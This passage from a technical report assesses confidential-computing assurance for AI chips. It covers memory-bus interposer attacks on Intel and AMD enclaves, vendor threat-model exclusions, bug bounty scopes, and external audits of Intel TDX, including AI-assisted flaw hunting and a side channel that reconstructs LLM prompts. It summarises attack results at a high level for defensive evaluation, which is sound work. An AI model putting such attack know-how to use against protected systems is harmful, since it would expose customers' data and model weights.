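TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier study from the same two universities. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key with a device that also cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than €50. This interposer interferes with memory traffic instead of only watching it. It makes multiple addresses point to the same memory location (aliasing), which gives the attacker access to protected data.

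| Study | Memory | Equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watches traffic | Extraction of an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory accesses | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches traffic | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and keys from an AMD virtual machine |

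The WireTap researchers see the two earlier attacks as complementary, since WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The distinction matters for repairs. Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can give additional protection against aliasing. It does not claim that this mode helps against passive observation, and TEE.fail worked on the fifth-generation processors.

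Intel and AMD changed their firmware after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the team behind Battering RAM. The newer attack defeated those defences too, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the announcement of a talk on both attacks.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that their products had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. In it, Intel says the research does not change its earlier statement that these physical attacks are out of scope. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap and Battering RAM, and pointed to a 2021 publication that had already excluded such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned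 no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a team that included three of the Battering RAM researchers.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Both companies had published it years before, and they sell these processors mainly for data centres with guards and locked doors. TEE.fail does not harm a customer who fears only that intruders will take over the hypervisor or that a curious administrator will log in from home, as long as the machine really is in such a building. Stronger encryption would also have reduced speed or memory capacity for all customers, including the many who have no reason to fear physical attacks.

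But the limits of the promise are easy to misread. *SEV SNP*, a presentation by AMD's Brijesh Singh, includes physical access in the threat model, but only for "offline" attacks such as cold boot, in which someone recovers data from memory after cutting the power. This excludes interposers, which work while the machine is running. In a passage about hostile software on the host, enclaive lists aliasing among the attacks that SEV-SNP aims to prevent. A reader could easily take this to cover Battering RAM, which creates aliases with hardware.

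People inside a guarded building may also be able to reach the chips. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible sources of access, and says that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM, an interposer attack, without leaving any trace. If so, the attack would defeat tamper evidence unless a separate seal or sensor recorded that someone had opened the server. Without such a record, the probability of detection in the deterrence condition above would fall towards zero, and a covert attacker could behave like an open one.

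Excluding physical attacks is hardest to accept when the operator is the adversary. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. But the company that runs the chip normally also decides who can enter the room where it is kept. The customer is then protected from the operator's software but must trust the operator to keep everyone, including its own staff, away from the memory. An export restriction is even less protected, because the owner it is supposed to restrain has the chip.

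A feature can also depend on a component with a narrower threat model. NVIDIA designed GPU-CC to withstand a tap on the link between CPU and GPU, but GPU-CC depends on CPUs whose makers exclude taps on the link between CPU and memory from their threat models. An operator who can reach one of these links can usually reach the other.

### Proving where a machine is

Physical attacks can also affect customers of well-guarded data centres, because attestation proves that a machine is genuine but not where it is or who looks after it. An attacker with a TEE machine at home could pass it off as one in a cloud company's building, then use an interposer to read whatever the customer sends.

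Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. The organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each CPU it manages, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. In tests of a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TEEs. Intel already offers a similar endorsement for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers. Chuang and colleagues report that after the disclosure, users of TEEs began moving to checks of location or cloud provider.

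These checks restore most of the value of attestation if the customer trusts the organisation that signs. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. The scheme therefore helps a hospital that trusts a particular cloud company to guard its servers, but does little for a government that wants to restrain that company.

### One chip or every chip

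The "$1,000 attack" needs some care as a description. The figure covers equipment and leaves out the working time of six specialists. It is more useful to separate the cost of developing an attack, R, from the cost of applying it to each further chip, c. For n chips the total is:

total cost = R + n × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack costs $2 million to develop and then $100 per chip, while another needs no research but takes $50,000 of laboratory work per chip. The second is cheaper for a single chip, but the first costs less beyond about 40 chips. For 10,000 chips, the first costs $3 million in total and the second $500 million. If removing a restriction makes each chip worth $30,000 more to its owner, the owner would pay the first attack's average of $300 per chip but not $50,000. A class break like the first attack is therefore the greater danger to a rule that covers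 thousands of chips. Once someone publishes the method, R also falls close to zero for everyone else.

How far an attack spreads depends on what it extracts. Giving each chip its own key is safer than using one key for all, as AMD's shared microcode key showed. Similarly, in TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked one computer on the Secret Network blockchain and obtained the master key held by every computer on the network. Reading data on many separate servers would be slower, because someone has to fit a device to each. But one extracted key is enough to forge attestation reports until the maker or customers stop accepting it.

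A software-only attack usually costs much less per chip than a physical one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates one on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack extracts the secret from which the processor derives the key that signs its SEV-SNP attestation reports. Each chip has its own secret, so the attack must be repeated on each one, but this requires no soldering or visit to the data centre. That makes it more serious than a physical attack with the same result when an owner has thousands of such processors.

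O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a variety of chip designs would limit the damage, since one attack would work on only a fraction of chips. They also expect the replacement of AI chips every two or three years to offer some protection, provided that each generation fixes the flaws of the last. But flaws often persist. AMD's faulty signature check remained in several generations of processors, and Intel's notice on TEE.fail covers three generations.

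An expensive attack on one chip can still be worthwhile if the chip holds something valuable enough. A company that runs the same model on 10,000 GPUs has the same weights on all of them, so a thief needs to succeed only once.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

In the white paper that defines SEV-SNP's threat model, AMD (2020) tells readers to interpret each description of the technology as a goal, not as guaranteed performance. Buyers who want a testable claim will therefore often have to write it themselves. The claim should name the asset, the attacker, the attacker's access, the budget, the duration, and the exact hardware and firmware. Certification laboratories score similar factors formally.

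"The GPU supports confidential computing" is not testable in this sense. A model owner could replace it with this:

*A cloud operator with administrator rights and physical access to the server, but without the means to open the chip packages, cannot obtain a customer's model weights with $100,000 and six months of work.*

TEE.fail is strong evidence that this claim is false for a GPU paired with one of the affected Intel CPUs, if the owner releases the weights based on attestation alone. It has no bearing on the weaker claim that the feature holds against attackers without physical access. On a server with an EPYC Milan processor, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* would count against even that weaker claim. A bug bounty that excluded physical attacks could test only the weaker claim.

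For an export licence the asset is the restriction itself, and the claim has to allow for an attacker who can sacrifice chips:

*An owner with 1,000 chips, who is willing to destroy 50 of them and can spend $10 million over two years, cannot make the rest run without a valid licence.*

In a covertly adversarial setting, a government could accept a weaker claim that adds the condition "without leaving traces that an inspector would find". It could also add a limit on the attacker's cost per chip, because an owner who spends the whole $10 million to unlock three chips does little harm to the policy.

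One successful attack within the stated limits refutes a claim that a feature withstands attackers with those limits. A failed attack supports the claim only as far as the testers came close to the limits. For example, a failed attack after three weeks of work with $10,000 of equipment would be weak evidence that the feature withstands an operator with six months and $100,000.

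## What does a bug bounty show?

A bug bounty is a chip maker's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Many bounties are open to almost anyone, so they can attract people with skills that the maker's own staff lack. But the maker decides which products and attacks qualify for payment, and it usually controls what the public learns about the findings. A bounty is therefore evidence only about the attacks it pays for, and only to the extent that capable people tried them.

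### From report to payment

The maker first publishes the rules for taking part and the scope, which is the list of products and attack types that the bounty covers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all run their bounties through Intigriti, a company that connects researchers with firms, and researchers report the flaws they find there. Intel rewards a flaw only if it is new to Intel and the researcher demonstrates it on a version that Intel still supports. Intel promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

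Engineers then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real and the product is in scope. They also score the flaw's severity, normally from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects the access an attacker needs and the harm an attack can do. The reward depends mainly on this score and the type of product. The maker then fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE number and the researcher's name. Apple normally decides on a reward after the fix, but it pays sooner if the researcher captures a Target Flag, a value Apple has placed behind a protection to show whether someone has broken it.

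Intel pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays nobody if its own staff already knew of it, so the number of rewards can understate what outsiders found. Counting reports instead can overstate how much testing took place. Apple says it receives many reports that language models generated and no person validated, and for 180 days it may stop processing submissions from people who keep sending such reports.

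A disclosure programme that pays no reward otherwise works much like a bug bounty. It gives people who come across a flaw a safe way to report it, but little reason apart from public credit to look for one.

A 2026 case shows how much depends on a bounty's scope. MrBruh's *The RCE that AMD wouldn’t fix* describes a flaw in AMD's automatic updater, which downloaded programs over an unencrypted connection and ran them without checking a signature. AMD's bounty excluded attacks that intercept traffic, so AMD rejected the report the day it arrived. After a blog post about the flaw drew attention, AMD reviewed the flaw, asked MrBruh to take the post down, and issued a fix about four months after the report. AMD paid nothing, although the flaw scored 7.7 out of 10, according to TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty*.

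A report can therefore describe a serious flaw and still earn no bounty. AMD also forbids researchers to discuss a flaw without its consent, even when it has rejected the report as out of scope, so customers may never hear of similar cases.

### What NVIDIA pays for

NVIDIA's public bounty does not cover the hardware security features of its GPUs. In 2026, it offered $150 to $15,000 for flaws in two software products, the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit. The Container Toolkit lets containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system, use a GPU. The CUDA Toolkit contains the compiler and libraries developers use to write GPU programs. The covered item closest to the hardware is the interface to the GPU driver, which is in the lowest tier, where the top reward is $5,000.

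The rules also exclude much of what someone attacking confidential computing would do. NVIDIA does not accept attacks that need physical access or that intercept a connection. For the Container Toolkit, it also rejects findings that assume control of the software that runs the containers. This last exclusion is reasonable for a tool designed on the assumption that the machine's administrator is trustworthy, but GPU-CC is meant to protect against an administrator who attacks it.

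NVIDIA's unpaid programme is much broader, covering all its products and services and explicitly including GPUs. Someone who found a flaw in the GPU's firmware or attestation could report it there for credit. The exclusions for physical access and intercepted connections apply here too. NVIDIA probably wrote them with websites and ordinary software in mind, since the same page deals at length with cookies and web forms. Read literally, though, they would exclude a tap on the PCIe link, which NVIDIA designed GPU-CC to withstand. Both programmes forbid researchers from publishing their findings without NVIDIA's consent.

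NVIDIA may have tested more in private. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced two private bounties for the following six months, one focusing on NVIDIA products and one on "core AI elements". It does not say whether either includes GPU firmware or confidential computing, and the results are undisclosed.

NVIDIA's acknowledgements page credits a long list of outsiders with finding flaws in its products. It also credits the company's own Offensive Security Research team, with as many as 20 flaws at a time. But the page does not show which product each flaw affects or whether anyone received a reward. To find out how many of the flaws concern GPU firmware, a buyer would have to look up every CVE number.

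The public bounty is therefore no evidence for or against the security of GPU firmware or confidential computing. It pays nothing for breaking them, so its results would look the same whether they were strong or weak. The unpaid programme is very weak evidence, because people could report flaws through it but few have a reason to spend months looking for them. The private bounties might be good evidence, but a buyer cannot rely much on them without knowing their scope and results.

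### How Intel, AMD and Apple compare

Intel and AMD include hardware in their public bounties. Apple has a bounty for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that process AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. PCC's purpose resembles that of GPU-CC, since Apple promises that even its own staff cannot read users' requests, though PCC is not a chip that others can buy.

| Bounty | Top reward | What it covers | Physical attacks |
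|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (public) | $15,000 | Two software toolkits | Excluded |
| AMD | $30,000 | Listed EPYC, Ryzen and Radeon products, and one software tool | Excluded if the attacker has to open the case |
| Intel | $100,000 | Supported Intel hardware, firmware, software and cloud services | Excluded if the attacker has to open the case, and for firmware flaws that need physical access |
| Apple (PCC) | $1,000,000 | PCC software and the data it processes | No listed reward |

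A bug bounty's top reward is a poor guide to its other rewards and to which attacks qualify. Intel pays up to $100,000 only for critical hardware flaws, and at most $30,000 for critical flaws in firmware and $10,000 for those in software. Intel generally accepts attacks by a malicious operating system, so an attack on TDX by the host's own software would probably qualify. TEE.fail would have earned nothing from Intel or AMD, because it requires equipment inside the server.

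AMD's bug bounty terms list two generations of EPYC server processors, the 9004 and 9005 series, but not EPYC Milan or any of AMD's Instinct AI chips. The software-only attack that extracts the secret behind Milan's attestation key would therefore earn no reward, although AMD reserves the right to publish such findings.

Apple pays the full $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code on PCC with any privileges they choose. It pays up to $250,000 for reading a user's request data, or $150,000 if the attacker needs a privileged position in the network. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists physical or internal access among the threats the bounty addresses, but the table of rewards has no entry for attacks that involve opening a server. Apple says it will consider rewarding any issue with a significant impact.

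Apple has also published a detailed security guide, the source code of some key components, and a research environment that runs the PCC server software on an ordinary Mac. The environment is a virtual machine with an adapted start-up process and a virtual version of Apple's security processor, so researchers can use it to study the software closely but not to test the physical chips on which PCC's attestation depends.

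### What Intel's bounty found

Intel's figures for 2024 give an idea of what a large bounty finds. SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* lists 272 flaws in software, 81 in firmware and 21 in hardware. Intel paid bounties for 53% of the 374. According to Bryant, 84% of those were in software and the rest were in firmware, which means roughly 166 rewards for software, 32 for firmware and none for hardware. Intel's own researchers found all 21 hardware flaws.

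Bryant's explanation is that hardware flaws are among the hardest to discover and need specialised knowledge. That is plausible but incomplete. Intel's staff have design files that outsiders lack, and an outsider earns nothing for a flaw the staff have already found. The count may also omit physical attacks that Intel considers out of scope. In 2025, for example, Intel declined to issue a CVE for WireTap and Battering RAM.

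Outsiders can find hardware flaws. Bryant counts ten that they have discovered in AMD's newest platforms since early 2023. He gives five AMD examples, and the discoverers he names worked for organisations such as Google, Meta, ETH Zurich and the security firm IOActive, so they probably did not depend on rewards for a living. A bounty seems to work best where many people already have the skills and tools, as with software.

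In 2022, Intel tried a different format that addressed some of these limits. Tech Newsday's *Intel Launches Bug Bounty Expansion For Elite Hackers* reports that Intel invited 20 researchers to an event, gave them computers, and asked them to look for physical attacks, among other things. In the public programme, researchers have to obtain their own equipment.

### DARPA's contest for secure processors

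Two public contests offered money specifically for breaking hardware protections, and their organisers published the results. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the first from July to October 2020 on processors from its SSITH programme, which were designed to block common ways of exploiting hardware weaknesses through software. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* lists five designs, two from Lockheed Martin and one each from MIT, the University of Michigan, and a joint team from SRI and Cambridge.

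More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the contest, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). They found ten flaws, seven critical and three of high severity. None was in Morpheus, the Michigan design, according to RISC-V International.

The Morpheus result is better evidence than a data sheet, because a weak design could well have failed this test. But the effort was smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Researchers spent an average of about 22 hours each, or three working days. If they had divided their time evenly among the five designs, Morpheus would have received about 2,600 hours, well over a year of work for one person. DARPA gives no breakdown, so Morpheus could have received much less.

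The result also applies only to software attacks. The designs ran as emulations on reprogrammable chips, which researchers accessed through Amazon's cloud. Nobody could put a probe on a Morpheus chip, so the contest did not test how well it would withstand an owner with physical access.

DARPA had loaded the processors with deliberately vulnerable programs for people to exploit, but most of the ten flaws reported in the contest came from a more open challenge, to write any program that broke a processor's security claims. Most of the critical flaws arose where hardware, firmware and the operating system interact. These layers interact in many places on an AI chip, and a bounty that covers only one layer may miss the flaws there.

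### Raspberry Pi's contest for the RP2350

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from its new RP2350. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small chip that controls other devices, with secure boot and circuits that detect fault injection. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes the target as a 128-bit secret protected by secure boot and a memory read lock. The organisers also made a test board that made the chip's power supply and clock easier to access. Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten* reports that they gave applicants secured chips and allowed both hardware and software attacks.

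Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company then received four valid submissions and paid the full amount for each. All four attacks needed physical access. One was not quite complete, since it could not yet tell certain neighbouring bits apart. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired, found another attack outside the contest.

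Some of the flaws could not be fixed in chips already sold. Raspberry Pi also lowered its estimates of how well its fault detectors work and of how much a laser attack costs. The lower cost estimate is useful for a threat model because it means more people can afford the attack than the designers had assumed. Muench, Cullen and colleagues later described in *Security through Transparency* how they had extracted secrets despite the chip's dedicated countermeasures.

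The contest shows that an unclaimed bounty is not strong evidence of security. A buyer who looked at the RP2350 in September 2024 would have seen a public prize, a chip that anyone could attack, and no successful break, even though the flaws were already there. Marius Muench, one of the winners, called his attack a multi-month project with many dead ends, so a one-month deadline was probably too short for this kind of work.

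### Does an unclaimed reward show what a break costs?

An unclaimed reward may put a lower bound on the cost of a break. The economic argument is that anyone who could break the feature for less than the reward would do so and keep the difference. If that is right, a $100,000 reward that nobody has claimed means a break costs more than $100,000.

But researchers do not know beforehand that they will succeed, or that nobody else will report the same flaw first. Someone who cares only about the money will therefore try only if:

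probability of being paid × reward > cost of the attempt

A $100,000 reward justifies spending up to $10,000 on an attempt with a 10% chance of being paid. If nobody claims the reward, a buyer could conclude at most that such an attempt costs more than $10,000, and even that depends on several conditions.

The reward has to exceed what the flaw is worth elsewhere, or the finder may sell or use the flaw instead of reporting it. In the earlier example of an export restriction, unlocking a chip was worth $30,000 to its owner. For an owner with 10,000 chips, a method that worked on all of them would be worth $300 million, far more than any of the bounties above. Honest researchers would still report the flaw, but a bounty is weak evidence about people who have a better offer. Apple's rewards reflect this competition. They target attacks comparable to those of commercial spyware companies, and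 Apple pays up to $2 million for a method that completely takes over a device over the network without any action by the user.

A bug bounty is also informative only if skilled people take part. Few researchers can attack a chip's start-up code or inject faults with a laser, and they have other work to choose from. SiliconANGLE's *Intel report highlights continued security assurance investments, growing bug bounty program* (2024) reports that Intel's bounty programmes had a record 256 participants in 2023, but that discoveries rose in software and fell in firmware and hardware. An unclaimed hardware reward is weak evidence that the hardware is secure if most participants were looking at drivers.

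Researchers also need chips and documents. Raspberry Pi's contest met this need with a cheap chip and a special test board. AI chips are harder to study. A data-centre GPU may cost more than NVIDIA's top reward, and a researcher who rents a virtual machine gets only a customer's access, not the operator's. NVIDIA also hasn't published a full specification of GPU-CC, so researchers have to spend time reconstructing how it works before they look for flaws.

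People attempt breaks for enjoyment and recognition as well as money. Muench wrote that he had enjoyed the RP2350 contest, and its winners gained a published paper and some fame. If people will attempt a break even when the reward does not cover their costs, an unclaimed reward is stronger evidence that the break is difficult. A rule against publishing weakens this evidence because it removes much of the non-financial motive.

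A maker can get a better estimate by raising an unclaimed reward until someone collects it, as Raspberry Pi once did. SecurityWeek reports that in 2025 Apple raised rewards in categories where nobody had yet demonstrated an exploit, including $1 million for unauthorised access to iCloud. A claimed reward shows that the money, together with any other benefits, was enough to make at least one capable person try.

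Current rewards are too small or too narrow to test the two claims set out earlier. The claim about model weights involves an operator with physical access and $100,000. Intel's top reward is also $100,000, but it excludes attacks that involve opening the server. The claim about export licences involves an owner with $10 million who is willing to destroy chips. Apple's top PCC reward is $1 million, and it is for remote attacks.

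### Questions to ask about a bounty

A buyer whose supplier points to a bounty as evidence of security can ask:

- Does the scope name the feature, the chip and the firmware version that the buyer will use?
- Would the maker pay for an attack by the adversary the buyer fears, such as a host administrator or an owner who opens the case?
- What is the highest reward for that particular attack, and how does it compare with what the attack would be worth to a criminal, a competitor or a government?
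- Did participants get chips, documentation and source code, or did they have to buy and reconstruct everything themselves?
- How many people with hardware skills worked on this feature, and for how many hours?
- Has the bounty ever produced a finding of this kind? If all its rewards went to flaws in drivers, it may not be able to find flaws in a root of trust.
- Can researchers publish what they find, including reports that the maker rejects?
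- What happened to the valid reports, and did anyone independent check the fixes?

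## What does an external audit show?

In an external audit, people from outside the product team spend weeks or months examining agreed parts of a product, usually with the maker's help. Unlike bug bounty participants, auditors can report what they examined and how long they spent on it. Their results are therefore better evidence of a product's security than an unclaimed reward, but only for the components, version and kinds of attack they covered.

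The main public examples are audits of Intel's TDX, one of the CPU protections that GPU-CC can rely on. Google has audited TDX twice and Microsoft once.

### From scope to published report

The maker and the auditors first agree on the scope, including which version to examine and which attackers to consider. The maker then provides design documents, often source code, and sometimes machines for testing.

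The auditors list the ways an attacker might break the product and work through the list. They read code by hand and run tools that search it for common mistakes. Because code that looks dangerous may be harmless in practice, they may test a suspected flaw by writing a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates the attack. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes suspicious code that the auditors tried and failed to exploit. Intel then confirmed that the processor's behaviour blocks the attack.

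The maker's engineers triage the findings and write the fixes. Ideally, the auditors then test the fixes and publish a report. In this case, Google relied on Intel's statement that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities. A retest by the auditors would have been better evidence, because a fix can be incomplete or introduce another flaw.

A flaw may become public long after auditors find it. Intel released the fixes between September and December 2025 but set the disclosure date for February 2026. It argued that cloud companies need several months to test and install an update to such privileged software, and that customers need time to change which versions they accept in attestation reports. These are good reasons for a delay, but in the meantime customers may rely on a feature that its maker and auditors know has a serious flaw.

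### How much the auditors can see

Auditors with full access have the source code of every layer, the hardware design and machines to test on. Auditors with no inside access have only what a customer could get, and spend part of their time figuring out how the product works. All three TDX teams had partial access.

Partial access is a problem if the other parts depend on the missing one. For TDX, the missing part is MCHECK, a program that verifies that a server's configuration is safe before TDX starts. Intel delivers it encrypted with its microcode. Google's first audit, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), warned that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise the whole start-up chain, but neither Google's first team nor its second had MCHECK's source code. Microsoft's team excluded MCHECK from its review, although *Technical Report of Joint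 Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that all the components the team reviewed rely on it.

| | Google's first audit | Microsoft's audit | Google's second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | TDX 1.0, before release | TDX 1.5 | TDX 1.5, in production use |
| Duration | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Source code | TDX module and its loaders | TDX module and its loaders | TDX module, with a brief look at the loaders |
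| Test equipment | None | Software emulator | Server that runs TDX |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Highest severity score | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The TDX module in the table is the Intel-signed software that manages the protected virtual machines. The loaders check and install it. None of the teams had the processor's hardware design. Aktas and colleagues write that some aspects of their review are therefore "based on trust".

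### The audit before release

Google wanted assurance that TDX was secure before offering it to cloud customers. Its review team included members of Project Zero, a Google group that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products. The reviewers and Intel's engineers shared an issue tracker and met regularly, which let the reviewers resolve questions that the documents didn't answer.

The team considered 81 attack vectors, or possible routes of attack. It confirmed 10 security flaws and recommended five further changes as extra protection.

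The most serious flaw was in a signed Intel program that sets up TDX in a highly privileged processor mode. The program mishandled interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work, when it left this mode. Untrusted code could exploit this to run with the same privileges and compromise every protected virtual machine on the server. The team also noted that all Intel programs of this type run in the same mode, so a flaw in one unrelated to TDX could still break TDX. They advised carefully reviewing any such program before a production system uses it.

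Intel fixed nine of the flaws in code. For the tenth, it changed its guide for manufacturers who write the start-up firmware (BIOS), so protection against that flaw presumably depends on whether they follow it.

According to Google Project Zero, Intel fixed all ten flaws before the final release. Fixing flaws before release is the main advantage of an early audit. Because these flaws were fixed that early, they have no CVE numbers, and a buyer who judged TDX 1.0 by its public vulnerability record would not see them. A product that was thoroughly audited early can therefore have a shorter public record than one that nobody examined.

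Only two of the ten flaws were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its intended memory. Most were logic errors that arose from the complexity of Intel's processors. Programming languages can prevent many memory errors automatically, but Aktas and colleagues note that logic errors are much harder to eliminate.

The auditors concluded that TDX, as deployed on fourth-generation Xeon processors, met "a high security bar". That was a reasonable conclusion about version 1.0, but version 1.5 then added almost 35,000 lines of code.

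### Two audits of the same new feature

The most important addition was live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, for example so the operator can repair the first. The operator's software carries out the migration but must not be able to read or alter the virtual machine during the move.

Microsoft's researchers worked on version 1.5 with Intel's security researchers and finished with a two-week session on site. They built an emulator that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware, and later released it as open source. Four of the six vulnerabilities they found were in live migration.

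One of the four flaws came from a circular dependency in the design. A helper virtual machine protects the data during a migration. Customers could trust the helper only if the attestation data were correct, but the security of the attestation data during the migration depended on the helper. A malicious operator could therefore give its own virtual machine the attestation data of a customer's virtual machine and receive the customer's secrets. Intel fixed the flaw by preventing a migration from changing the record of which helper was in use.

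Google's second team examined live migration again in 2025 and found another way to break it. The hypervisor on the receiving server could switch an arriving virtual machine into a debugging mode, which gives the host complete access to the machine's memory. The TDX module checked that an arriving machine was not in this mode, but the host could change the setting after the check, so an auditor who looked only at the check would have missed the flaw.

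The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, which TDX's threat model already assumes the attacker has, and one server can act as both sender and receiver. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real hardware. It works only on virtual machines configured to allow migration, and Google says it had never enabled live migration for its customers. Customers of other companies could check their attestation reports to see whether their virtual machines allow migration.

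The remaining four vulnerabilities scored between 4.1 and 4.4 and could leak the TDX module's own confidential memory. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the collaboration, reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

It is unclear whether the debugging flaw was already in the code when Microsoft's team worked on it. Either way, live migration had serious flaws after a competent audit.

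Two audits can give an estimate of how many flaws remain if the teams work separately on the same version. If they find a and b flaws, and m of these are the same, then:

estimated total = a × b ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. This calculation can't be done for the TDX audits, because Intel fixed the flaws Microsoft found before Google began. A maker that wanted the estimate would have to commission two audits in parallel.

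### What the AI tools contributed

Google's second team used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for flaws, and NotebookLM to look things up in Intel's long specifications. Gemini did best on Spectre gadgets, which are pieces of code that could leak secrets when a processor guesses wrong. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a check in a program and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces may remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data.

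The team asked Gemini to examine 97 functions of the TDX module, one at a time. The search took about five hours and produced about 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and many others concerned harmless code or memory that the attacker could read anyway. Sorting them took the team about three days and left 16 gadgets:

- Intel had already fixed nine.
- Five were new, and Intel assigned them three CVE numbers.
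- Two would be exploitable only on processors that behave differently from Intel's.

The AI search therefore led to three of the audit's five vulnerabilities and took a few days' work. It was less efficient for memory and logic errors, because experts had to check each of Gemini's plausible reports by hand, which took most of the time. The TDX code was also slightly too long for the model to process at once, and Gemini often got the threat model wrong, in which the host itself is the attacker.

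Gemini found nine gadgets that Intel had already fixed, which shows that the method can find real ones. These nine could also help to measure its detection power, the probability that a test finds a flaw if one exists. If the code contained 12 fixed gadgets in all, for example, Gemini would have found 75% of them. Its five new gadgets would then suggest that there were six or seven new ones in total, with one or two still undiscovered. Google did not give the total number of fixed gadgets, but other auditors could do so with little effort.

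These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models may do better. Attackers can also use such models, and Intel has published the TDX module's source code.

### Flaws that came to light after the audits

The February 2026 bulletin in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced the fixes for the second audit's five vulnerabilities and also listed a sixth. The sixth is a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of operations) and is not in Google's audit report.

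On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud announced several more flaws in TDX firmware. They could allow an attacker who controls the host to bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google rated the group High and said that the flaws affected all its confidential virtual machines that use TDX. It had already updated its servers.

Whether an audit could have caught these flaws depends on where they were. The bulletin refers to six Intel advisories, two of which concern the TDX module, according to *Safety Information on Intel Products 2026.3 IPU*, a list from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn. In one of the two, Intel (2026) describes improper authentication. All three audit teams had the module's source code, so they could have found this kind of flaw. Google's second team either missed it in 2025 or had no chance to find it because Intel added the faulty code later.

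Another of the six advisories describes a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that Intel (2026) fixed with a microcode update. Google's bulletin does not mention a more serious flaw in the same processors, which involved overlapping regions of protected memory. Intel (2026) rated that flaw High and also fixed it in microcode. The audits were unlikely to find either flaw, even with more time or better tools, because the teams reviewed the TDX module and its loaders and had no access to microcode.

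A third possibility is that the auditors know about a type of attack but leave it out of scope. Google's second team did this with side channels that reveal which parts of memory a virtual machine uses. At about the same time, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay* (2026), built a tool that lets a host follow a protected virtual machine's memory accesses, and used it to reconstruct the prompts that users sent to language models.

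The leak occurs during tokenisation, the step that splits a prompt into the short pieces of text a model works with. The program looks up each piece in a table, and the pattern of lookups shows which pieces the prompt contains. The reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3. The attacker needs control of the host's software but no physical access. Tokenisation usually runs on the CPU, so GPU-CC does not prevent the attack.

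An audit could have caught this, and one nearly did. In 2023, Aktas and colleagues discussed several ways for a host to observe memory accesses, and Hornetz and colleagues built on their work. But the first Google team had no test machines, so they could not measure how much a real program would reveal. The second team had a machine, and one of its members, Daniel Moghimi, also co-wrote *TDXRay*. The necessary skill and equipment were therefore available in 2025, and the audit missed the problem only because of its scope.

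Intel does not regard the attack as a flaw in TDX. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the virtual machine can prevent such leaks by following the company's programming guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* likewise treats the techniques as already known and out of scope for its own processors. Customers are therefore responsible for a protection that many probably assume the chip provides.

### Audits of complete AI services

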